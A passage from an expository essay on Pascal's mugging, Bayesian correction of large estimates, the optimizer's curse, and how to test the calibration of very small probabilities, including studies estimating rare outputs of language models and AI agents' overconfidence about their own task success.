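Karnofsky contrasts this with a common way of being cautious, which is to assume a 99.99 per cent chance that the estimate is completely wrong. An estimate of a million is then still worth 100, because the remaining chance stays at one in 10,000 however large the estimate becomes, much as Pascal's credence stayed at 10⁻¹⁶. When Ord mentioned his paper with Hillerbrand and Sandberg on flawed arguments, Karnofsky objected that it allowed for error in the same way.

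More evidence can also reduce how much the formula shrinks a large estimate. If 100 independent estimates each have an error of 10 and their average is 10, the average has an error of only 1, so the corrected estimate is 5 instead of 0.1. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the average has an error of about 3.3 and the corrected estimate is about 0.8. This is why Karnofsky puts more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support.

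### How much depends on the prior's tail

A normal prior assigns almost no probability to very large values. Under the assumptions that reduced an estimate of 10 to 5, an estimate that high would occur less than once in a trillion tries, so an agent that saw one would have good reason to doubt its prior. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas, 2013) quotes a real example from the researcher Carl Shulman. Vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charities in rich countries. Under a normal prior, a charity has only a one in tens of thousands chance of being more than four standard deviations above the median, and a one in hundreds of billions chance of being more than seven.

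Karnofsky said that the same analysis works if the bell curves describe the logarithm of the value, which makes very large values less surprising. The formula still applies, but the conclusion about large claims does not. Suppose the prior has a median of 1, and the prior and the error each have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. A claim of 10¹⁰ has a base-10 logarithm of 10, which the formula halves to 5, so the corrected median is 10⁵. The remaining uncertainty has a variance of one half on the logarithmic scale. This makes the mean higher than the median by a factor of 10^(1.151 × 0.5), or 3.8, so the claim's expected value is about 4 × 10⁵.

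The correction lowers the estimate by more than four orders of magnitude, but the corrected value is still hundreds of thousands of times that of the median action. Each hundredfold increase in the original claim also raises the corrected value tenfold.

A power law has an even heavier tail. The probability of a value above X is proportional to X^(−α), so a larger α means a thinner tail. If the error follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of s orders of magnitude, the correction divides every claim far above the prior's minimum by the same number, 10^(2.303(α − ½)s²), which is about 200 when α = 1.5 and s = 1.

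| Claim | Normal prior, error as large as the claim | Log-normal prior, error of one order of magnitude | Power law with α = 1.5, error of one order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 3,800 | 5,000 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.8 × 10⁵ | 5 × 10⁷ |
| 10²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 3.8 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁷ |

All three priors make large values rare, but they differ by 37 orders of magnitude on a claim of 10²⁰. The agent may not be able to tell from past experience which prior to use, because their curves can look very similar over the range of values it has seen.

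With a log-normal prior, the agent can still keep large claims from dominating by widening the error bars as the claims grow. A claim of 10¹⁰ with an error of ten orders of magnitude is worth about 17, close to the 14 that the average action is worth under that prior. So the agent can ignore the claim, but only if it believes the estimate is that bad. If it thinks an error of one order of magnitude is more realistic, the claim is worth 4 × 10⁵ again.

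The width of the prior matters for ordinary estimates too. David Barry, another commenter on Karnofsky's post, started from a published figure of $100 per life saved for a certain kind of health programme, and assumed this figure described the best 5 per cent of charities doing that work. On that assumption, the typical charity saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95 per cent span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, but for about $260 if they span only one. Barry thought this difference explained much of the disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, a group that relied more heavily on such figures. He later noticed that he had forgotten to correct the $100 itself.

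### The reply about existential risk

Many people read Karnofsky's argument as a case against charities that try to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Kaas wrote his reply with funding from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity that works on the risk from AI and so had a stake in the answer. He accepts that a sensible agent corrects its estimates and gives an example in which the correction works as Karnofsky says.

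An imaginary invention, the metawidget, has a 49.99 per cent chance of being worth 0, a 50 per cent chance of being worth 1 and a 0.01 per cent chance of being worth 100. Its expected value is 0.51. An analysis then reports that it is worth 100. Such analyses are correct half the time and otherwise give one of the three values at random, so this report is four times as likely if the true value is 100 as if it is 0 or 1. The report raises the expected value only to 0.54.

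But if the rare outcome is worth a million instead of 100, it contributes 100 to the expected value before the report and about 400 after it, so it dominates the decision either way. The correction can make such a payoff negligible only if the agent thought it almost impossible beforehand. Kaas argues that nobody has good grounds for that much confidence about existential risk.

Kaas bases his figures on simple estimates. An asteroid the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth about once every hundred million years, so the chance of an impact in any century is about one in a million. A search costing about $100 million ruled out an imminent one. Kaas reckons that the search saved, in expectation, one living person for every $10,000 or so, along with a small share of humanity's future. He puts international aid at about $1,000 per life. A researcher had estimated that work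 on AI risk saves eight lives per dollar, or roughly one for every 10 cents. That work would be no better than aid only if the estimate had at most about a one in 10,000 chance of being right, even if future generations count for nothing.

Kaas also tests the prior with an imaginary coin that always lands heads if humanity has a vast future that people can act to protect, and is fair if not. An agent that would be convinced by 40 heads in a row can't have started with a credence far below 10⁻¹², because 40 heads multiply the odds by only about 10¹².

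Karnofsky had defended his low prior by saying that people could have predicted enormous value for many past actions, few of which succeeded. Kaas replies that a few failures are only moderate evidence. If each such project has a 10 per cent chance of success, ten in a row will fail about 35 per cent of the time. That record could justify dividing the estimate by a small number, but hardly by 10,000.

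Kaas adds that correcting an estimate can count the prior twice. If the person who made the estimate has already reduced it from 10 to 5 to allow for what similar projects achieve, an agent that applies the same correction will get 2.5. The formula applies only to estimates that don't yet include the prior, and a published figure rarely comes with enough detail to check whether it does.

Kaas and Karnofsky agreed more than they seem to in this exchange. Kaas doesn't think a donor should support the first charity to name a large enough number, and he expects organizations to overstate their own effectiveness. In *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), Karnofsky calls an interest in global catastrophic risks "the right answer". Karnofsky's correction is most convincing against claims whose only support is their size. When a claim has a plausible mechanism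 and some evidence, the result of the correction depends on the tail of a distribution, which neither of them could measure.

### The optimizer's curse

Shrinkage becomes more important when an agent compares many options. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate will on average get less than it expected, even if every estimate is unbiased. For example, if all the options are worthless, the agent will pick the one whose estimate has the largest upward error.

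With 100 options, for example, each error has a 99.3 per cent chance of being below 2.46 standard errors. The chance that all 100 are below that is 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about one half. The winner therefore has an even chance of appearing at least 2.46 standard errors better than it is, and the average overestimate is slightly larger.

The overestimate is much larger if the errors are in orders of magnitude. The last two columns of the table assume that every option is truly worth 1, and show the winner's apparent worth when its error is of average size on the logarithmic scale.

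| Options | Winner's average error, in standard errors | Apparent worth, if one standard error is a factor of 10 | Apparent worth, if one standard error is a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 35 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 320 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1,700 | 3 million |

The number of options matters less than the width of the error bars. Going from 1,000 options to a million only raises the winner's average error from 3.2 to 4.9 standard errors. But a search through long shots has both many options and wide error bars, because it is easy to think of new long shots and hard to estimate any of them to within a factor of 100.

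The average disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. With three equally good options, it is 0.85 standard errors. It falls to 0.54 if their true values are one standard error apart, and to 0.07 if they are three apart. These figures come from *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation. For long shots, differences in true value reduce the disappointment only a little if the error bars span several orders of magnitude and the true values differ by less.

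*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, says the problem is that the agent expects too much, not that it decides badly. That is true if all the estimates are equally noisy, because the highest estimate is still the best bet. If some are noisier than others, the agent also tends to choose the wrong option.

A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is labeled 50, which is accurate to within a coin or so. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their labels can be off by up to 19 in either direction, and the highest is 60. An agent that goes by the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets fewer coins than the first box holds.

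If an agent compares well-studied projects with speculative ones in this way, it will usually choose a speculative one. Suppose the estimates for 900 ordinary projects have errors of a factor of 2, the estimates for 100 long shots have errors of a factor of 1,000, and every project is truly worth 1. The highest estimate will typically be about 9 among the ordinary projects and over 10 million among the long shots.

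Smith and Winkler propose correcting every estimate before choosing. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 6 with an error of 3 is corrected to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with an error of 0.5 is corrected to 1.6, so their order reverses. The correction also removes the disappointment of choosing the highest estimate. Each corrected value is the average true value given all the estimates, and the agent chooses using those same estimates, so picking the highest corrected value adds no bias.

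The correction works only if the prior and the error bars are right. Suppose all 1,000 options are worthless, but the agent uses a prior with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors also have a standard deviation of 1, the correction reduces the highest estimate from 3.2 to 1.6, which is still 1.6 too high.

The agent can do better by learning the prior from the estimates themselves, which statisticians call hierarchical modelling. The variance of the estimates should equal the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. If 1,000 estimates have a standard deviation of 1 and the agent knows that each has a standard error of 1, the errors account for all the variance. The agent should then conclude that the options are all about equally good.

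For long shots, this approach has two weaknesses. If all the estimates share an error, such as an exaggerated value for the long-term future, the agent can't detect it from their spread. And if one option in a million is worth 10¹⁰, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly not include it, so the agent can't learn the part of the prior that matters most.

The optimizer's curse can also affect an agent that chooses without formal calculations. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) uses it to explain why the supermarket queue one picks tends to be slower than expected. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) finds it in donors' informal comparisons between charities. In such cases nobody has written down the error bars or counted the rejected options, so there is little to base a correction on.

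### Priors that fall as the promised payoff rises

An agent can protect itself against arbitrarily large promises only if its prior has a tail that falls at least as fast as the payoff grows. Solomonoff induction doesn't provide such a prior, because a short program can produce an enormous number. In reply to Yudkowsky's original post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for the tail to fall. If one person decides the fate of 10ⁿ people, only about one person in 10ⁿ is in that position, so before looking at the evidence, anyone should give themselves a chance of roughly 1 in 10ⁿ of being that person. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging notes that under this rule, which became known as the leverage penalty, the mugger can no longer make the offer more attractive by adding victims.

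The penalty has the advantage of coming from a count of people, so it is more than a convenient way to refuse muggers. But it doesn't obviously help Bostrom's Pascal, because the 10¹⁸ happy days on offer would all be his own. He could count days instead of people, and treat the day of this decision as one in 10¹⁸. The offer would then be worth 10⁻¹⁸ × 10¹⁸ = 1 day, exactly what the wallet is worth to him.

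*Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) raises a different objection. A poorly dressed stranger asks for five dollars and offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰. If the agent's credence in the offer is below one in a googolplex, it should apparently keep thinking the offer is bogus even after the stranger snaps their fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear. An observation that is 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely if the stranger is telling the truth as if they are lying removes only 100 of the 10¹⁰⁰ zeros after the decimal point. Kaas's coin would have to land heads more than 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ times in a row before the agent took the claim seriously. No human could live long enough to collect evidence that would offset such a low prior, whereas a single announcement could overturn a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in the earlier random-number example.

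The agent can also be practically certain that the offer is a fraud and still pay. If its credence is exactly one in a googolplex, the expected value of the offer is one life for five dollars, which no charity can come close to matching. If it then sees evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if the stranger is honest, the offer is worth 1,000 lives. *Pascal's Muggle Pays* (Mowshowitz, 2017), a reply to Yudkowsky, is named after this outcome. The agent needs a steeper penalty than Hanson's to refuse reliably. If its credence is one over the square of the payoff, the offer is worth one googolplexth of a life, and no evidence the agent could ever see would make it pay.

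People alive today appear to be near the start of what could be a very long history, and their choices may affect everyone who comes later. The leverage penalty makes that position extremely unlikely. Kaas lists some explanations that would make that position an illusion: humanity may be living in a simulation, interstellar travel may be impossible, or some future technology may make extinction almost inevitable. An agent that applies the penalty strictly has to prefer one of these explanations to the ordinary view of history, even without direct evidence for it.

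Some defenders of steep priors argue for them without counting people. They say that if any action could have infinite expected value, an agent couldn't compare its options, so it has to assume that large effects are correspondingly unlikely. On this view the assumption is like Occam's razor, which nobody can prove from experience but everyone needs in order to learn from it. Kaas replies that a probability has to come from a model of the world, and that an agent can't choose one just because it leads to sensible decisions. *Against the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Penalty* (Mennen, 2017) rejects both this penalty on large effects and the assumption that makes it seem necessary, that value grows in proportion to the number of lives.

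Even an agent that finds Hanson's argument convincing can't be certain of it. Kaas points out that if the agent treats its doubt about the penalty as an ordinary probability, it becomes vulnerable to the mugging again. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a one in a million chance that the penalty is a mistake, and that without it he would give the mugger's promise a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. His credence then never falls below 10⁻²², however many lives the mugger promises to save. A promise to save 10³⁰ lives would have an expected value of at least 100 million lives, so he would hand over his wallet.

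## Testing whether small probabilities are calibrated

Pascal's one-in-a-million doubt about the leverage penalty is itself an estimate, and a single mugger can't show him whether he makes such estimates well. To test his calibration, he would have to collect the claims he gave a one-in-a-million probability and count how many turned out to be true.

Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent cases. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when np reaches 3.0. A tester who sees no events in n cases can therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any probability above about 3/n. To support a claim that p is at most 10⁻⁶, the tester needs three million comparable cases without an event, and more if events occur.

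| Events seen | 95 per cent upper bound | Cases needed to support 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7.8 million |
| 10 | 17/n | 17 million |

An agent can pass this test and still be badly calibrated. If the right probability is 10⁻⁷, an agent that estimates 10⁻⁶, ten times too high, will pass the three-million-case test 74 per cent of the time. If 10⁻⁶ is right, the agent will pass only 5 per cent of the time, because three million cases contain three events on average. The tester has to see some events to check both whether the estimate is too high and whether it is too low. Ten events in ten million cases put the probability between about 0.5 and 1.8 in a million.

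For Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶, even the one-sided test needs 3 × 10¹⁶ muggers. At one mugger per second, that would take about 950 million years.

Refuting a tiny probability takes much less data than supporting one. If an agent gives 10⁻⁶ to a thousand independent claims and one of them comes true, either the agent is miscalibrated or something with a one in a thousand chance has happened. Goodwin and Wright's *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* cites the Black Monday stock market crash of 1987, a fall of 20 standard deviations. Under the bell curve that financial models often assume, a fall that large has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ on any given day, so one day was enough to reject the model. Fifty earlier years without such a fall, or about 12,500 trading days, would have supported an upper bound of only 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ on the daily probability.

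### Which cases are comparable

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent and share the same probability. If three million cases come in 1,000 batches, and all the cases in a batch succeed or fail together, the tester effectively has only 1,000 independent cases and a bound of 0.3 per cent.

A mixed set of claims can also hide a large error. Suppose an agent correctly gives each of ten million lottery tickets a 10⁻⁶ chance of winning, but also gives a 10⁻⁶ chance of disaster to each of 100 new technological risks when the true chance is 1 per cent. The tester should expect 11 events instead of 10, a difference far too small to notice. The agent would look well calibrated, although its estimates for the new risks are 10,000 times too low.

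Testing the risks separately would avoid this, but leave only 100 cases. Goodwin and Wright describe the same trade-off between defining an event precisely and having many past examples of it. They say the number of terrorist attacks of any kind worldwide in a year is easier to predict than the number of kidnappings by terrorists in a week. A set of numbers in the British lottery of the time had a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of being drawn, which anyone could calculate from the rules without a record of past draws. There were no such rules or past cases for estimating the chance of the Gulf Stream stopping within twenty years.

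An agent's accuracy on larger probabilities may not carry over to very small ones, so testing only the larger ones is an unreliable shortcut. Suppose the correct log odds are always 0.95 times the agent's stated log odds. Its estimates of 50 per cent are then exactly right. When its estimate is 1 per cent, the correct figure is 1.26 per cent, and a tester would need about 7,000 claims at that level to detect the difference. When its estimate is 10⁻¹⁶, the correct figure is about 6 times as high.

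If the multiplier is 0.8, a tester could detect the fault from a few hundred claims at 1 per cent, but an estimate of 10⁻¹⁶ would be about 1,600 times too low. The tester could correct that estimate only by assuming that the same multiplier applies at such small probabilities, and no data from that range could confirm the assumption.

### What scoring rules charge for a thousandfold error

A tester can compare two forecasters with a scoring rule, which grades a stated probability against what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better under both rules. Both are proper, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its real credence.

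If the right probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Even a perfect forecaster pays the last term, so the charge for the error is (p − q)². For the logarithmic score, the charge is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Confusing 10⁻³ with 10⁻⁶, in either direction, adds on average only about 10⁻⁶ per claim to a forecaster's Brier score, or 0.001 in total over 1,000 claims. Changing the forecast for a single even-odds question from 50 to 51 per cent moves the score by about 0.01, ten times as much. A forecaster who wants to win a tournament scored this way therefore has almost no reason to think hard about tiny probabilities.

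Under the logarithmic score, stating 10⁻³ when the right probability is 10⁻⁶ adds about 0.001 to the penalty on average, and the opposite mistake adds about 0.006. Understating adds more because the event then happens once in a thousand claims, and the penalty when it does is 13.8 instead of 6.9. If a forecaster states a probability of zero and the event happens, the penalty is infinite.

The logarithmic score does not reduce the amount of data needed. If no events occur, a forecaster who gives each claim a probability of 10⁻⁶ gains 0.001 per claim over one who gives 10⁻³. After 3,000 claims the lead is 3, so the record is e³, or about 20, times as likely under the first forecaster's probabilities as under the second's. By the rule of three, ruling out a probability of 10⁻³ also takes 3,000 cases without an event.

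Penalties for error also shrink with the probabilities. Under the logarithmic score, confusing 10⁻¹³ with 10⁻¹⁶ adds an expected penalty of only 10⁻¹³ to 6 × 10⁻¹³, depending on which is correct, although an error of that size could lead Pascal to hand over his wallet in the Pascal's mugging thought experiment. A tester can instead base the penalty on the ratio between the estimate and the correct probability, so that a thousandfold error gets the same penalty at any level, but this requires an experiment in which the correct probability is known.

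### Tests with a known answer

Wu and Hilton set up such an experiment with three small language models of one, two and four layers. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. These models always output the highest-scoring token, so only the input was random. The inputs were strings of eight kinds, including hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and English words.

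For each kind of input, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random strings and counted how often it output each token. They then picked 256 tokens with frequencies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and tested how well various methods could estimate those frequencies using only 65,536 runs, which is too few for plain sampling. The frequencies used to check the estimates are themselves imprecise at the lower end. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured frequency is uncertain by about half.

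They graded the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If q is the right probability and p the estimate, the loss is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

The Itakura–Saito loss depends only on the ratio between the true and stated probabilities. It is also proper, unlike the simpler method of squaring the error in orders of magnitude. When Pascal thought 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻¹⁸ equally likely, his average was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Stating that average minimizes his expected Itakura–Saito loss, but under the simpler method he would minimize his expected loss by stating 10⁻¹⁶.

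Importance sampling tended to do best, followed by methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal numbers and extend it into the tail. Both beat the best constant guess. Many methods often returned zero, for which the Itakura–Saito loss is undefined, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's outputs with a formula, axᶜ + b, whose constants they fitted using the known answers. An agent estimating a real long shot has no such answers, so we can't expect its estimates to be as accurate.

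Parulekar and Liu repeated the test in July 2026 without this adjustment, on the same models, kinds of input and range of probabilities. Their loss is

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how much worse it is to understate than to overstate. With ε = 0, setting α to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and setting it to 1.5 penalizes overstating and understating by the same factor equally. Parulekar and Liu also multiply each loss by q^(α−2) so that rare and very rare events count equally. The table shows each rule's penalty for a thousandfold error, with ε = 0 in the last row.

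| Rule | 10⁻³ stated, 10⁻⁶ right | 10⁻⁶ stated, 10⁻³ right | 10⁻¹³ stated, 10⁻¹⁶ right | 10⁻¹⁶ stated, 10⁻¹³ right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻²⁶ | 10⁻²⁶ |
| Logarithmic | 0.001 | 0.006 | 10⁻¹³ | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Itakura–Saito | 5.9 | 992 | 5.9 | 992 |
| Parulekar and Liu, α = 1.5 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |

The multiplier that makes the penalties in the last row equal depends on the right probability, so an agent that is unsure of that probability no longer does best by stating its average. If it considers 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻¹⁸ equally likely, it should state 10⁻¹⁶, as it should under squared logarithmic error.

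The ranking of the methods depended on how the loss treated underestimates. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, one of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods, gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's method, which applies splitting to the model's internal numbers, was closer to the right values overall, but its errors varied more from token to token. It had the lowest symmetric loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied for the lowest on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do best because it tended to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

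Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone checking a model for catastrophic failures may prefer a method that overestimates their probability. An agent estimating its chance of a vast reward has reason to avoid overestimates, because they would lead it to pay more Pascal's muggers.

While tuning their method, Parulekar and Liu also found that the loss was typically about five times higher when they assumed a bell curve for the internal numbers instead of a distribution with heavier tails. The heavier-tailed version still severely underestimated some probabilities, most visibly for hexadecimal strings, and they traced these errors to a poor fit in the tail.

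### Rare behaviour in larger models

As probabilities get smaller, known answers to test against run out much sooner for larger models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them across 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

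They then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each request from far fewer samples. They report that 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴, and that their estimates agreed with the results from all 10,000 samples. But if a request produced no harmful answers in 10,000 samples, its true rate could still be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁴ by the rule of three. The comparison therefore can't confirm estimates much lower than that.

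Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate that is accurate for one wording may therefore be far off for another that a person would consider equivalent.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model's answer exceeds 20,000 tokens, using random prompts assembled from the vocabulary of a separate, smaller model. With the same source of prompts, the estimates ranged from 100 per cent for Phi-4-reasoning to 0.13 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort was about 0.03 per cent after 3,700 runs.

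Changing the source of the prompts changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimate was 55 per cent with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.9 per cent with prompts built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues point out that each figure is the probability for a different set of prompts, so neither is a mistake. They caution against treating either as the rate in ordinary use.

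They checked their method against plain sampling in four cases, and each time the average of five runs fell within the margin of error. They limit their claims about accuracy to the range these checks covered and say that "substantially deeper probability estimates are not validated in this study". This limit is hard to avoid, because such a method is most useful where plain sampling takes too much computation, which also rules out a direct check. Even Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion runs are millions of times too few to check an estimate of 10⁻¹⁶.

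### How people forecast unlikely events

People who forecast world events have much shorter records than these. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) uses data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament to examine whether precise numbers make forecasts more accurate. Jeffrey Friedman, a co-author, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped forecasters most when the probabilities were very small. His example was the difference between 5 and 2 per cent, so this is evidence of skill at probabilities tens of thousands of times higher than one in a million. A tournament with 500 questions, all about unlikely events that didn't happen, would support an upper bound of only 0.6 per cent on how often such events occur.

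Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme events, and his co-authors called research on superforecasters a "masquerade" because, in their view, tournaments can't measure the risk of such events. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a reply, rejects the accusation but leaves open how much the research can improve judgments of rare, high-impact events. It also questions how Taleb and his co-authors can justify extreme caution without tacitly judging the probabilities of these events themselves. That objection is fair, but tournament records contain too few rare events to show that anyone judges their probabilities well.

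*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) also describes ordinary tournaments as a poor fit for existential risk, because forecasters learn only slowly whether they were right and it is hard to find short-term questions that stand in for the long-term outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, ran a tournament on catastrophic risks in 2022, but nobody can yet score its forecasts for the end of the century.

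Even without a score, inconsistent answers can reveal errors. The institute says in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually underweight a very unlikely event or treat its probability as zero, but overweight it once someone asks them to think about it. An employee of the institute, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, said the team was surprised by how much a question's framing affected answers in a survey of the public. The employee expected framing to matter less for superforecasters, who should be less confused by the difference between probabilities and odds, and added that forecasting low probabilities "is very little studied".

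If two ways of asking for the same probability give answers 1,000 times apart, at least one answer must be off by a factor of about 32 or more, whatever the true probability is. A tester can therefore find some large errors without waiting for any of the events to occur. Consistent answers would not prove calibration, because they could all be wrong by the same factor.

Some biases raise people's estimates of tiny probabilities and others lower them. Goodwin and Wright note that people tend to overestimate the chance of events that are easy to recall and to give almost no chance to events that have never happened. People may also focus too much on the chance of a single step. If each of 100 components has a 90 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all of them work is about 1 in 38,000. Someone who starts from 90 per cent and adjusts downwards is unlikely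 to adjust far enough. Because these biases act in opposite directions, no single correction will suit every forecast.

Much less is known about how well AI systems forecast near 0 and 1. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) offers related evidence from language models that read patients' symptoms, listed possible diseases and stated their confidence in each. Eight small models put the right disease first in at most 4.6 per cent of cases involving ultra-rare diseases, compared with about 40 per cent for less rare ones, and their stated confidence in the ultra-rare cases was far too high. Larger models did better, but were right in at most 22.4 per cent of these cases. Although the diseases were rare, the correct confidence was often several per cent, so these results don't show whether the models can tell a probability of 10⁻³ from one of 10⁻⁶.

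### What AI agents predict about their own work

An agent's predictions about its own effort and success are far easier to test than its estimates of small probabilities, because every task it attempts gives a result. If its time estimates are typically off by a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, the 222 tasks that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko timed are enough to measure its average bias to within about 8 per cent.

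In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their own success on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Each model read the task and stated its probability of succeeding before making 32 separate attempts. The table shows how many percentage points higher the average prediction was than the actual success rate on two sets of tasks.

| Model | 100 easier tasks | 89 harder tasks |
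|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 |

GLM-5.2 is a large model and the other two are small. All three lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell. On the easier tasks, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21 and the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. The small models therefore did worse than an agent that always predicted 50 per cent, which would have scored no worse than 0.25.

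On one of the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88 per cent chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts. Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32, which puts the upper bound on its success rate at about 9 per cent, so 32 attempts were enough to refute its prediction.

Moderate overconfidence about ordinary tasks can become a large error in the estimate for an unlikely outcome. On the easier tasks, Qwen3.5-9B predicted success about 80 per cent of the time and succeeded 42 per cent of the time. If it made the same error for each step of a plan that needs ten such steps to succeed, it would estimate the plan's chance of success at 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. The right figure would be 0.42¹⁰, or about 0.017 per cent, more than 600 times lower. With GLM-5.2's smaller error, the estimate for a ten-step plan would be only about five times too high. Testing an agent on the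 separate steps is therefore an easy way to find errors in a small probability that nobody could test directly, provided the steps resemble tasks it has already attempted.

Error bars can be very wide even when an AI's abilities are measured directly rather than estimated by the AI itself. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it gave one model an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, a range of almost three orders of magnitude. If a model succeeds at nearly every task in a test, the results set a lower limit on its time horizon but barely constrain the upper limit, much as a run of cases without an event can't show how small the event's probability is.

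## Whether a well-calibrated agent would still be misled

If Pascal's credences were perfectly calibrated, exactly one in 10¹⁶ of the offers he rates at 10⁻¹⁶ would pay out. He could still hand over a million wallets and get nothing back. His estimates of the average gain per offer would be correct, but they would mislead him if he took a favourable average to mean that he would come out ahead, because he almost certainly would not.

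Perfect calibration on exactly the offers an agent faces is also hard to achieve. A tester can usually check only whether the agent is calibrated over all its claims together. An agent that passes that check can still be far too optimistic about the few offers it accepts, and then its estimates mislead it even on average.

### Losing almost every bet

If Pascal accepts Bostrom's offer a million times, he gives up a million happy days for an expected 100 million. The chance that at least one mugger delivers is 10⁶ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰, so the probability that he loses every bet is 99.99999999 per cent. To have an even chance of winning once, he would have to meet a mugger every day for about 19 trillion years.

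With larger probabilities, a million bets are enough. If a ticket costs 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of paying 11, the expected profit on a million tickets is 100,000, with a standard deviation of about 3,300, so a calibrated agent that buys them is practically certain to make a profit.

An agent that chooses the best action given calibrated forecasts has no swap regret, the measure Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) use to judge forecasts in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*. Swap regret is how much more an agent would earn on average if it replaced one of its actions with another throughout, such as refusing Pascal's mugger every time it had paid. In their example, a calibrated forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance of rain on half of all days and 80 per cent on the other half. Someone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50 per cent chooses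 correctly on 80 per cent of days, and no other rule based on the forecast does better.

This holds for every decision because forecasts are calibrated if and only if no agent who treats them as true probabilities has any swap regret, a result that Bairaktari and colleagues take from earlier work. With calibrated forecasts, each action earns on average exactly what the agent calculated.

Pascal would therefore be 99 days worse off per offer, on average, if he refused instead of accepting. But that average covers far more offers than he will ever see. In the million he does see, refusing would almost certainly save him one day each time.

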